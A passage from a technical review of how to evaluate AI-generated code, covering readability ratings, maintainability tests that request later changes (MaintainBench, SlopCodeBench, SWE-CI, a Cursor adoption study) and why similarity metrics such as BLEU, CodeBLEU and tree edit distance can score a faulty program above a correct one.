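Six of the ten language models tested were small, and the large ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now far out of date. The results also depend on how the correlation is calculated. Scalabrino's model has a correlation of only 0.31 for Java in CoReEval, but 0.59 to 0.69 on the same three sets of snippets in Wang and Barr's test. This is probably because CoReEval pools the three sets, whose raters may have used the scale differently, while Wang and Barr compare snippets only within a set. Pooling would lower the language models' result for Java as well.

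It can't explain the result for Python, because all the Python snippets come from the Dorn set. People rated only 1.7% of them as unreadable, which left little variation to predict. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.52 on the whole Dorn set isn't a result for Python, because the set also includes Java and CUDA. In CoReEval, both people and models rated CUDA as much less readable than Python, so part of the 0.52 may reflect the language rather than the quality of the code.

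Detailed instructions improved the explanations more reliably than the scores. In *From Metrics to Models* (2026), Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues report that when the prompt listed specific criteria, the share of explanations that mentioned the structure of Java tests rose from 15% to 94%, but the scores became more variable. Scores can also differ between runs of the same prompt, as they did in 9% to 15% of the executions in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025).

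### Finding code readable and understanding it

A rating records a reader's impression, so a reader could give Program B, the short and tidy bar-chart script with the wrong error bars, 5 out of 5 without noticing the mistake. To measure understanding, researchers give readers a task, such as working out what the code prints or finding a bug, and record how long they take and whether they answer correctly.

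Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, used both kinds of data to test SonarSource's metric. They collected ten earlier studies with 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations, roughly half of them Buse and Weimer's ratings. For each study they averaged the results by snippet, correlated the averages with Cognitive Complexity, and then combined the correlations across studies:

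| What the studies measured | Studies | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range across results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

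If the metric works, time should rise with complexity while ratings and correct answers fall. The metric's correlation with time is good by the standards of the field. In an earlier experiment with professional developers, Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics and found only one that correlated with time, at 0.11. But the metric's correlation with correct answers is close to zero. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers make up for difficult code by spending longer on it, which would increase the time without reducing the number of correct answers.

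The metric therefore gives some indication of how long people will take to understand code, but very little of whether they will understand it correctly. Snippet length may partly explain the result for time, since longer snippets take longer to read and usually have more branches, and the analysis did not hold length constant. The analysis also provides no evidence for SonarQube's default limit of 15, because only two of the ten studies included any code above it.

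### Similar scores, different problems

The largest recent comparison of human and AI code readability is *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* by Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026). They took 1,000 Python functions from public projects and 1,735 solutions from the programming site LeetCode, all written before 2022, and had GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen 3.5 solve the same tasks. To score the results, they built their own readability model, starting from 61 features used in older readability models. On the Dorn snippets, it separated readable from unreadable code with 74% to 78% accuracy, depending on how many features it used.

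The AI code scored higher for readability than its human counterpart in 57% of the comparisons with project functions and 51% of those on LeetCode. The overall difference is statistically significant because there were 13,263 pairs, but the effect is small (r = 0.104). Readability scores did not differ significantly between solutions that passed their tests and those that failed.

Two of the researchers then read 1,000 pairs, each made up of the human version and the highest-scoring AI version, and labelled what was wrong with the lower-scoring one. These are the label counts for the six most common problems:

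| Problem | Human code | AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Poor structure | 24 | 16 |
| Poor naming | 22 | 21 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

The human version scored lower in 733 pairs and the AI version in 267, so the order within each column matters more than the raw counts. People left out explanations and formatted their code inconsistently, while the models wrote needlessly elaborate code and comments that repeated it. The models also called unfamiliar libraries without explanation, used several variables for one purpose and scattered blank lines. An average score hides these differences, and the Maintainability Index would reward the redundant comments.

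The labels depend on the scoring model, which misclassifies about a quarter of snippets. Its scores determined both the AI version and the member of each pair to examine, so the table could easily omit a problem that none of the model's features reflects. Still, unnecessary steps are a good first thing for a reviewer of generated code to look for. Scores rose when the prompt included style instructions or a list of things to avoid instead of only the task description, but differences in the prompts accounted for less than 30% of the variation.

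### When agents set out to improve readability

Coding agents, which edit whole projects with little supervision, sometimes state that a change is meant to make code more readable. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched the messages attached to 1.38 million agent changes, or commits, for words like "readability" and "clarity". They found matches in 4,115 commits, or 0.3%. Of these, 577 changed Python files, and the researchers could use Radon to analyse the code before and after 403 of them.

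The Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of the 403 commits. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in 9.7%, and 71.5% of the commits made the code longer. Either many of the commits failed or the index is a poor measure of what they did.

For the typical commit, the drop seems to be an artifact of the index. The median change was −0.12 on a scale of 100, and the median commit added 2.6 source lines. Under the index's formula, adding 2.6 lines to a 200-line file lowers the score by 0.12 points through length alone. Some standard improvements also count against the code. For example, when an agent moves a deeply nested block into its own clearly named function, many readers would find the result easier to follow, but the change adds lines and raises the file's total cyclomatic complexity by 1 because every function starts at 1.

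The commits may still be partly at fault. Horikawa and colleagues read a sample of 231 and found that 42.4% addressed complex, long or inadequate logic, yet complexity fell in only 9.7% of commits. Some simplifications leave the branches unchanged, so both figures can be right, but the gap is large. The average change in the index, −3.25, was also much worse than the median, so a minority of commits lowered it a great deal. Those commits may have bloated the code or, as the researchers suggest, included unrelated new features.

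Only human readers comparing the versions without knowing which came first could decide between these explanations, and the study had none. It is therefore weak evidence on whether agents make code more or less readable. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined a broader group of clean-up commits with a Java tool and found small improvements in code size and in the dependencies between parts of the code. The number of code smells, patterns that suggest poor design, hardly changed.

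### Whose readability?

Readers disagree too much for any single score to suit them all. One Buse and Weimer snippet, which is concise but has cryptic names and no indentation, received both 1 and 5 from different raters. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) sorted ratings into unreadable, neutral and readable, then tested a hypothetical perfect general model that always gives the most common answer for each snippet. They measured how well it predicted each person's answers using the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. The perfect model scored 0.53 on the Scalabrino ratings and 0.39 on Buse and Weimer's. Scalabrino's model scored 0.39 and 0.30, so general models have limited room to improve.

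Average readability ratings vary much less than individual ones. In the Scalabrino set, the ratings of a snippet have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the standard error is 0.3 for an average of nine ratings and 0.64 for an average of two. A model can therefore predict the average rating fairly well and still mispredict how readable the person who has to maintain the code will find it.

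Personalised models try to predict how readable a particular developer will find a piece of code. Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o three snippets with a developer's own ratings and asked it to predict that developer's other ratings. It did slightly worse than Scalabrino's general model on both the Buse and Weimer and the Scalabrino datasets. GPT-4o is an old model and three examples are very few, but the ratings were also part of the problem, because some followed no pattern that a model could learn. The researchers checked 384 pairs of ratings from each dataset, each pair by the same person, and found no difference in the code that could explain the ratings in 32% of the Buse and Weimer pairs and 23% of the Scalabrino pairs.

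*Personalization of Code Readability Evaluation Based on LLM Using Collaborative Filtering* (Hiraki, Hamamoto and colleagues, 2024) had more success with a technique from shopping sites, which recommend what similar customers liked. The method asks a developer to rate 30 snippets, finds the most similar earlier rater, and adjusts the language model's scores with a correction fitted to that rater. This lowered ChatGPT 3.5's average error from 1.05 to 0.82 points on the five-point scale. But a correction fitted to a randomly chosen rater lowered it to 0.92, so more than half of the gain came from correcting how the model uses the scale in general. The test involved only nine raters, and a different way of measuring similarity raised the error to 1.09.

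For most evaluations, it is more practical to ask several of the people who will work with the code to rate its readability, and to report the spread of their ratings as well as the average.

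## Testing maintainability by asking for later changes

The most direct way to test whether code is easy to change is to change it, since static metrics and readability ratings can only predict how a change will go. An evaluator adds a requirement, has someone implement it in the existing code, and records whether the change works, how large the edit is and what breaks.

### How a change test works

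The evaluator starts with two or more programs that do the same job and confirms that each passes the original tests. A maintainer, who can be a person or a model, then edits one of the programs to meet a new requirement. As in SWE-bench Verified, hidden tests check the new behaviour, and the original tests catch regressions (existing behaviour that the change broke). Everything except the starting program has to stay the same, including the maintainer, the instructions and the number of attempts. Otherwise, a difference in the results may come from something other than the code.

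Suppose `count_outliers` must also count values below a lower limit. In the working version, the maintainer adds an argument and extends one condition. The version that only returns 0 has the better Maintainability Index, but the maintainer would have to write the whole function. A change can also reveal that Program B, the bar-chart script, calculates its error bars incorrectly. Suppose the scientist takes 16 measurements per group, with the same means and spread as before, and the maintainer sets `n` to 16. The reference program's error bars shrink from 1 to 0.5, but Program B's stay at 2 because it never uses `n` to calculate them.

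### MaintainBench and the choice of maintainer

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, applied this method to small Python problems. Their benchmark, MaintainBench, has more than 500 changed versions of problems from five older benchmarks. GPT-4o drafted the changes, solutions and tests, and people corrected them. There are four kinds of change:

- an extension that builds on the original function
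- a new interface, such as an extra optional argument
- a different data structure
- added error handling

GPT-4o-mini made all the changes in the main experiment, with instructions to edit as little as possible. The starting programs came from single models and from three systems in which several model agents divide up the work. One of these is the researchers' own MaintainCoder, which plans the program's structure before writing any code. These are the results for one set of contest problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model throughout:

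| Author of the starting program | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Pass@5 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 56.1 | 6.4 | 23.4% |
| AgentCoder | 60.9 | 8.3 | 18.0% |
| MapCoder | 63.6 | 8.2 | 15.6% |
| MaintainCoder | 60.5 | 2.7 | 27.3% |

AgentCoder and MapCoder raised both the maintainability index and complexity, although a higher index should mean better code and higher complexity should mean worse code. The program set with the highest index did worst after the change. On a second set of contest problems, MapCoder's code again had a higher index and higher complexity than the single model's, but its pass rate was about the same. The index in this study includes Radon's bonus for comments, which may be why it rose along with complexity.

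MaintainCoder did best after the change, but some of its lead may come from its programs being correct more often to begin with. It solved 57% of the original contest problems within five attempts, compared with 46% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

The figures for edit size also need careful reading. On APPS, a set of problems of mixed difficulty, the maintainer's edits came to 29% of the length of MaintainCoder's programs and 140% of the single model's. The edits were 19 and 17 lines respectively, so MaintainCoder's percentage was lower only because its programs were much longer. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage, arguing that good structure often takes more lines. But the percentage makes any padded program look easy to change, and so does their third measure, the similarity of the program's syntax trees before and after the edit.

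The result also depends on which model makes the change. On APPS, GPT-4o-mini's pass@5 was 50.5% with MaintainCoder's programs and 35.5% with the single model's. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash as maintainer, the figures were 63.5% and 62.5%, so MaintainCoder's lead shrank from 15 points to 1. When DeepSeek-V3 was the underlying model, the lead instead grew with the stronger maintainer, from 3 points to 8.5. An evaluator should therefore try at least two maintainers before calling one program more maintainable than another.

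### Building on human and AI code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on real projects. The researchers took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, deleted the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and did not already fix the benchmark's issue. The same agent then tried to fix the issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the rewrite.

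Starting from agent code lowered the resolve rate in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. Differences in cyclomatic complexity, Cognitive Complexity and Halstead volume did not predict which fixes would fail. A better predictor was whether the rewrite checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human code, for example by silently using a default value where the human code raised an error. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, the odds that it was the attempt on human code were 1.83 times as high if the rewrite differed in this way. The full statistical model still explained little of the variation in outcomes.

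Such differences are faults in behaviour that the tests missed, and they may matter more than the code's structure. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten newer models work through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. For some of the models, they also compared success rates on the next request when it started from human code and when it started from agent code that had passed every hidden test so far. The two rates were within 4 points of each other for every model. After a mistake that nobody had pointed out, the next request failed about twice as often. A pass rate that falls over a series of changes can therefore reflect hidden bugs in code that is otherwise easy to modify.

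All these maintainers were models. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?*, a study plan registered in 2024, describes a test in which human developers, working without AI, add features to code that others wrote with or without an AI assistant. *Echoes of AI* (2025), which reports the results, found no clear evidence that the AI-assisted code was more efficient to extend. Any speed advantage was small and statistically unreliable. The experiment predates the widespread use of coding agents, so it provides little evidence about code that an agent writes largely on its own.

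### SlopCodeBench: agents extend their own programs

A single change may be too little to reveal a poor design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents extend their own programs over three to eight steps, called checkpoints. It contains 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone will have to rewrite much of it later.

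At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design itself.

A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of checkpoints (29), and no model solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% when the earlier tests were excluded, and 66.8% when only the tests of core functions counted. Most of its programs therefore performed their core functions but failed on details, error handling or faults carried over from earlier checkpoints. With only 36 problems, small differences between models mean little.

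Orlanski and colleagues also track two static measures. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f gets a mass,

mass(f) = cyclomatic complexity of f × √(source lines in f)

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Take a program whose three functions have complexities of 3, 4 and 15 and lengths of 9, 16 and 25 lines. Their masses are 9, 16 and 75, so erosion is 75/100 = 0.75. If the agent split the largest function into two with a complexity of 8 each, erosion would drop to 0, whether or not the split made sense. Agents do sometimes split code sensibly: for *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a study of complexity feedback, researchers read 20 of the largest reductions and judged that 17 divided the code into named, testable concepts.

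Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other code in the program. A line that does both counts once.

Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity from 13 to 92, partly because the agent wrote a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options. For comparison, the researchers measured 473 human-run Python repositories at up to 30 points in their history:

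| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Change in erosion per step | +0.026 | +0.005 |
| Change in verbosity per step | +0.014 | +0.002 |

The gap in average levels is large, and only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. The rates per step are harder to compare, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the step between two sampled commits can be any size and usually affects a much larger project. The list of wasteful patterns also draws on habits seen in agents' code, which biases the comparison against them. Human code became more verbose almost as often as agent code did, but more slowly.

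Listing bad habits to avoid in the prompt made the code cleaner at the start. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code still got worse at about the same rate from one checkpoint to the next, except for GPT-5.4's, which improved over time. The cleaner code was also no more correct, and GPT-5.5 solved 9.2% of the checkpoints with this prompt, compared with 14.8% without it.

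Erosion probably does not make later changes fail. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, compared with −0.212 for the number of lines. Length also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint better (0.502 against 0.167). The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last, possibly because the code became less maintainable or because the later tasks were harder. Separating the two would require attempting the same late checkpoints on well-structured code. Newer models may also do better, since Kadam reports that maintainability rose with capability across thirteen current models.

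### SWE-CI: replaying a project's history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its changes from the history of real projects, whereas those in SlopCodeBench are invented. Each of its 100 tasks pairs an early version of a repository with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents start from the early version and try to pass the later version's tests. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later release with 226 tasks.

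After each round, the code gets a score a between −1 and 1. If the early version passes 50 tests and the later one 100, code that passes 80 has closed 30 of the 50 missing tests and scores 0.6. Code that passes only 40 has broken a fifth of the original 50 and scores −0.2. The overall EvoScore is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ = 1, every round counts equally, and a larger γ gives later rounds more weight. For example, an agent that scores 0.4 and then 0.8 ties with one that scores 0.8 and then 0.4 when γ = 1, but beats it by 0.67 to 0.53 when γ = 2.

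Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. These results reflect the models' maintenance skill more than the quality of their code. Every task starts from human code, and the same model usually writes the changes and then builds on them, so a low EvoScore can mean either that its early edits were poor or that it could not solve the harder requirements.

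Chen and colleagues also compared the finished code with the human version. Of the 20 models, 15 scored better than the humans on Pylint, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index. Improta and colleagues found the opposite for single functions.

### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks leave out the people who review and repair an agent's work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

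Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed. If complexity rises by 50% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others, adoption accounts for a rise of about 36% (1.5/1.1), assuming the groups would otherwise have changed alike. He and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

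Adoption led to lasting increases of 30% in the number of SonarQube warnings and 42% in total Cognitive Complexity. The number of lines added per month jumped at first, but the gain disappeared after two months. Much of the decline in quality came from growth in the codebase. With codebase size held constant, complexity was only 9% higher and the number of warnings did not differ significantly.

Projects with more warnings and higher complexity went on to add fewer lines. This is the closest the study comes to measuring the difficulty of later changes, but it does not explain why the early gain in speed vanished. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel that gain. They think some developers probably stopped using Cursor. They could not observe this because they identified adopters by a configuration file that usually stays in the project after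 developers stop. The tools of that period are also well behind current ones.

### Costs and limits

Testing maintainability by asking for later changes is expensive. One run of SlopCodeBench cost between $37 and $621 depending on the model, and tests with human maintainers cost much more. Patel and colleagues did not use human maintainers because that would have required recruiting too many developers.

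The result can also depend on which changes are requested. Adding a fourth group to a plotting script may be easy, while showing the individual measurements may require a complete rewrite. Changes from a project's history are realistic, but models may have seen them in training. Invented changes avoid this problem but reflect what the people who write them expect to matter. For code that will be put into use, it is probably best to choose several kinds of changes from the project's list of planned features.

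An AI maintainer is a good choice if agents will maintain the code, but it is a less reliable stand-in for a person. A model can read a 240-line function with seven near-identical pairs of branches at once and edit every pair, while a person may miss one. But a person who knows the project sometimes notices a wrong default value that a model accepts. If people will maintain the code, some of them should make at least a few of the test changes.

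## Comparing generated code with a reference solution

Many benchmarks come with a reference solution, and comparing generated code with it takes far less effort than having someone change the code. The comparison needs no tests and works even on fragments that cannot run. But all measures of this kind, from those that compare plain text to those that compare program structure, depend on the assumption that good code resembles the reference.

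### Comparing text

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of generated programs that have the same tokens as the reference in the same order. A token is a name, a symbol or a value. Neither bar-chart program matches its reference exactly, so exact match can't distinguish the correct Program A from the faulty Program B.

BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was designed for machine translation, gives partial credit. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the generated program's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where a repeated n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs there. Then

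BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short programs. It is 1 if the generated program is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the generated program, respectively.

To apply this to the example, we need Program A's code. It differs from the reference in these lines:

```python
fig, ax = plt.subplots(figsize=(9, 6))
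for group, mean in zip(groups, means):
    ax.bar(group, mean, yerr=error, capsize=4, color="orange")
```

The reference has 91 tokens if each quoted string counts as one and line breaks don't count. Program B has 84, and 78 of its 81 four-token runs occur in the reference. Its BLEU score is 0.90, and it falls short of 1 mostly because of the penalty for being shorter than the reference. Program A has 103 tokens, only 71 of its 100 four-token runs match, and its score is 0.78. Program B scores clearly higher, even though it is the one with the wrong error bars.

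Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to adapt BLEU to code by adding three parts:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weighted + γ · Match_syntax + δ · Match_dataflow

CodeBLEU's weighted part compares single tokens and gives a language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. The syntax part is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the generated program's syntax tree, ignoring names. The data-flow part traces which variables each value in the reference comes from and measures the share of these links that the generated program reproduces. These three parts and plain BLEU usually each have a weight of 0.25 in the final score, though Ren and colleagues recommend 0.1 for BLEU and the weighted part, and 0.4 for syntax and data flow.

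One of their examples shows why they added data flow. A function that should return `y` returns `x` instead, yet BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the syntax match is 100, so only the data-flow part can reflect much of the error. That part also matters most for Program B, where `error` no longer depends on `n`. At equal weights, however, a complete failure on data flow lowers the combined score by only 25 points.

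CodeBLEU scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. In another example, a Java function would not compile because it has a wrong type, an undeclared variable and a missing bracket. Its four component scores are 75.4, 74.9, 61.9 and 66.7, which give a CodeBLEU of 69.7. A correct function that differs from its reference only in the name of one variable gets 88.0.

### Removing common patterns and using embeddings

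Two unrelated Python programs share many n-grams because both are in Python. In *CrystalBLEU* (2022), Eghbali and Pradel remove these common n-grams before calculating BLEU. Their code counts all n-grams of one to four tokens in a large body of code and ignores the 500 most frequent. The right cut-off depends on the language. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) cites a recommended range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++, while *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) uses 50. CrystalBLEU scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies removed the same n-grams.

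CodeBERTScore uses a neural network trained on code to produce an embedding for each token, taking the surrounding code into account, then pairs up the tokens of the two programs whose embeddings are most alike. It can in principle recognise that `i` and `index` do the same job, but its scores cluster near the top of the scale. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (Ebrahim and Joy, 2026) compared pairs of Java programs, some copied and some independent, and found that nearly every pair scored above 0.99. The network also processes at most 512 tokens of each program.

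### Counting changes in the syntax tree

Tree edit distance (TED) is the smallest number of nodes that one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one syntax tree into another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixel to Coding*, convert it into a similarity score for their benchmark of scientific figures, FigCodeBench:

S = 1 − TED(generated, reference) / (nodes in generated + nodes in reference)

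Python's parser turns the reference chart script into a tree of 66 nodes, not counting the markers that record whether the program reads or assigns a name. Suppose a node's label includes its name or value.

- **Program B** has 60 nodes. Its one faulty line lacks the division, the division sign, the call to a function, the attribute `sqrt`, and the names `math` and `n`. That makes 6 deletions, so S = 1 − 6/126 = 0.95.
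- **Program A** has 74 nodes. The loop adds 8: the loop itself, the pair of loop variables (3 nodes), and the call to `zip` with its name and two arguments (4 nodes). Another 5 nodes have new labels: two figure dimensions, two arguments of `bar` and the colour. That makes 13 changes, so S = 1 − 13/140 = 0.91.

Tree edit distance also gives the faulty program, B, the better score because it weights every change equally. B's 6 deletions double the length of the error bars, while A's 13 changes are all harmless.

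The formula also produces rather high scores, since two trees with the same shape and no labels in common still get 0.5. Ebrahim and Joy used a version that divides by the size of the larger tree and would give that pair 0. That version gives B 0.91 and A 0.82, so a tree similarity score means little unless the study states its formula.

Song, Lothritz and colleagues found that tree edit distance correlates highly with established measures (*Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*). This is weak support for tree edit distance, because the established measures also give Program B the better score.

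### Comparing plotting calls

Chen and colleagues also use a measure designed for charts. They translate each drawing command into a general operation, so that `scatter` in Python and `geom_point` in R both become SCATTER. Then they count how many operations the two scripts share. If an operation occurs three times in one script and once in the other, it counts as one match.

precision = matches / operations in the generated script

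recall = matches / operations in the reference script

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The code for the reference chart creates the figure, draws bars and labels an axis. Programs A and B contain the same three operations, so both have an F1 of 1. The measure checks only which commands a script uses, not the values it passes to them, so neither A's harmless changes nor B's error lowers the score.

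It can still penalise a correct script for its style. If Program A had three separate `bar` commands instead of a loop, it would have five operations, three of them matching. Precision would be 0.6, recall 1 and F1 0.75, even though the picture would be the same.

| Measure | Program A (correct) | Program B (wrong error bars) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | no |
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Tree similarity | 0.91 | 0.95 |
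| Plotting-call F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Faulty near-copies and correct rewrites

Program B was made up for illustration, but Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, found the same problem in a systematic test. One of their examples is a function that checks whether a text reads the same backwards. Changing `!=` to `==` breaks the function, yet the broken version's surface similarity to the original, averaged over text and syntax tree, is 0.99, compared with 0.48 for a correct one-line rewrite.

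For the main test, they compared three kinds of program pairs: a slow program and a faster correct rewrite, two programs for different problems, and a program and a version of it with a small deliberate fault. They kept a faulty version only if its output differed from the original's on every test input. They also tested CodeScore, a language model trained to predict from the text of two programs whether they behave alike.

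| Average score | Correct rewrite | Unrelated program | Faulty near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

All four measures distinguish a correct rewrite from an unrelated program, and CrystalBLEU does this best, as its designers claimed. But every measure scores the faulty near-copy far above the correct rewrite. Evaluators need to detect small faults in programs that look right, and rarely need to detect that a model has solved an entirely different problem.

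A measure of behaviour should give the same score to every pair of equivalent programs. Across 1,000 such pairs, CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore tended to give higher scores to pairs with more surface similarity, with Spearman correlations of 0.87 and 0.88. CrystalBLEU's correlation was lower, at 0.59, partly because it often returned zero after removing nearly all the shared n-grams.

The test is deliberately hard. These measures would do better on a model's real mistakes, which include programs that look wrong as well as near-copies. The measures remain popular. Dristi and Dwyer found 93 publications from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in an evaluation.

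### Code similarity in FigCodeBench

In FigCodeBench, 24 models try to write the script behind a given figure in Python, Matlab, R or LaTeX. A jury of three models then rates how closely the resulting picture matches the original, from 0 to 100. The LaTeX results suggest that code similarity is misleading. Claude Opus 4.7's code was less like the reference than GPT-5.4's (CrystalBLEU scores of 0.028 and 0.162), but its pictures apparently matched the originals better (average jury scores of 51.81 and 40.43).

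But the two averages treat failed scripts differently. A script that doesn't run gets 0 from the jury, while its text still counts towards code similarity. The code measures are 0 only if the code is missing or can't be matched to a task. In LaTeX, 88% of Claude's scripts ran and 52% of GPT-5.4's. Dividing each jury score by the share of scripts that ran gives the average for working scripts:

| | Claude Opus 4.7, LaTeX | GPT-5.4, LaTeX | Claude Opus 4.7, Python | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Python |
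|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.036 | 0.177 |
| Tree similarity | 0.480 | 0.596 | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Plotting-call F1 | 0.437 | 0.630 | 0.312 | 0.502 |
| Scripts that ran | 88.5% | 52.4% | 99.3% | 79.5% |
| Jury score, all scripts | 51.8 | 40.4 | 79.2 | 42.9 |
| Jury score, working scripts | 58.6 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 53.9 |

Claude's LaTeX pictures led overall because its scripts ran more often. Among scripts that ran, GPT-5.4's pictures were much better, which matches the ranking by code similarity. GPT-5.4's working scripts may have been for easier figures, which would exaggerate its advantage. Either way, the LaTeX results don't show that code less like the reference draws better pictures. GPT-5.4 led on all three code measures although nearly half its scripts failed, so code similarity is a poor guide to whether a script runs.

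The Python columns make a better case against code similarity. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older open model, wrote code closer to the reference than Claude's on every measure. Its pictures were far worse, whether or not one includes the failures. (The Claude figure is the mean of the three judges' scores. The published average, 76.19, does not match them.)

These pairs are selected examples. Across all 24 models, code similarity correlates positively but loosely with the jury score. Spearman's correlation, calculated from the published Python averages, is 0.53 for plotting-call F1, 0.38 for CrystalBLEU and 0.31 for tree similarity. Counting only working scripts raises the three values slightly, to 0.61, 0.46 and 0.38. Plotting-call F1, the measure designed for charts, does best, but even at 0.61 a model with better pictures can easily rank lower. The correlations also compare whole models, so they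 don't directly show how well the measures choose between two scripts for the same figure.

### What early human studies found

Before tests became the standard way to evaluate generated code, researchers checked similarity measures against human ratings, with mixed results. Tran and colleagues studied translation between programming languages and found that BLEU had a correlation of 0.583 with human judgement, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

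Ren and colleagues reported much higher figures for CodeBLEU. Ten programmers rated the output of several systems from 1 to 5 on three tasks, and the Pearson correlation between CodeBLEU and the ratings was 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 for BLEU. But each correlation is based on the averages of only three or four systems, so the small advantage over BLEU could easily be due to chance. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with three points it must exceed 0.997.

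One task in the same study was to fix a bug in a Java function. The weakest system had a BLEU score of 90 out of 100, but people rated its output only 1.4 out of 5 on average. The best system had a BLEU score of 93 and an average rating of 2.0. A buggy function already shares most of its text with the fixed one, so even a useless answer gets a high BLEU score.

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) examined how large a difference in scores must be to show that one model is better than another. It compared six measures, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, with developers' ratings of the usefulness of generated code on a scale from 0 to 4. For one-line Python answers, no measure could identify the better model with 95% certainty if the scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100. For program classes describing the cards of a computer game, which all follow the same template,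 a difference of 2 points was enough. Papers at the time often claimed progress based on smaller differences. ChrF, which compares runs of characters, agreed with the developers' ratings better than BLEU or CodeBLEU did.

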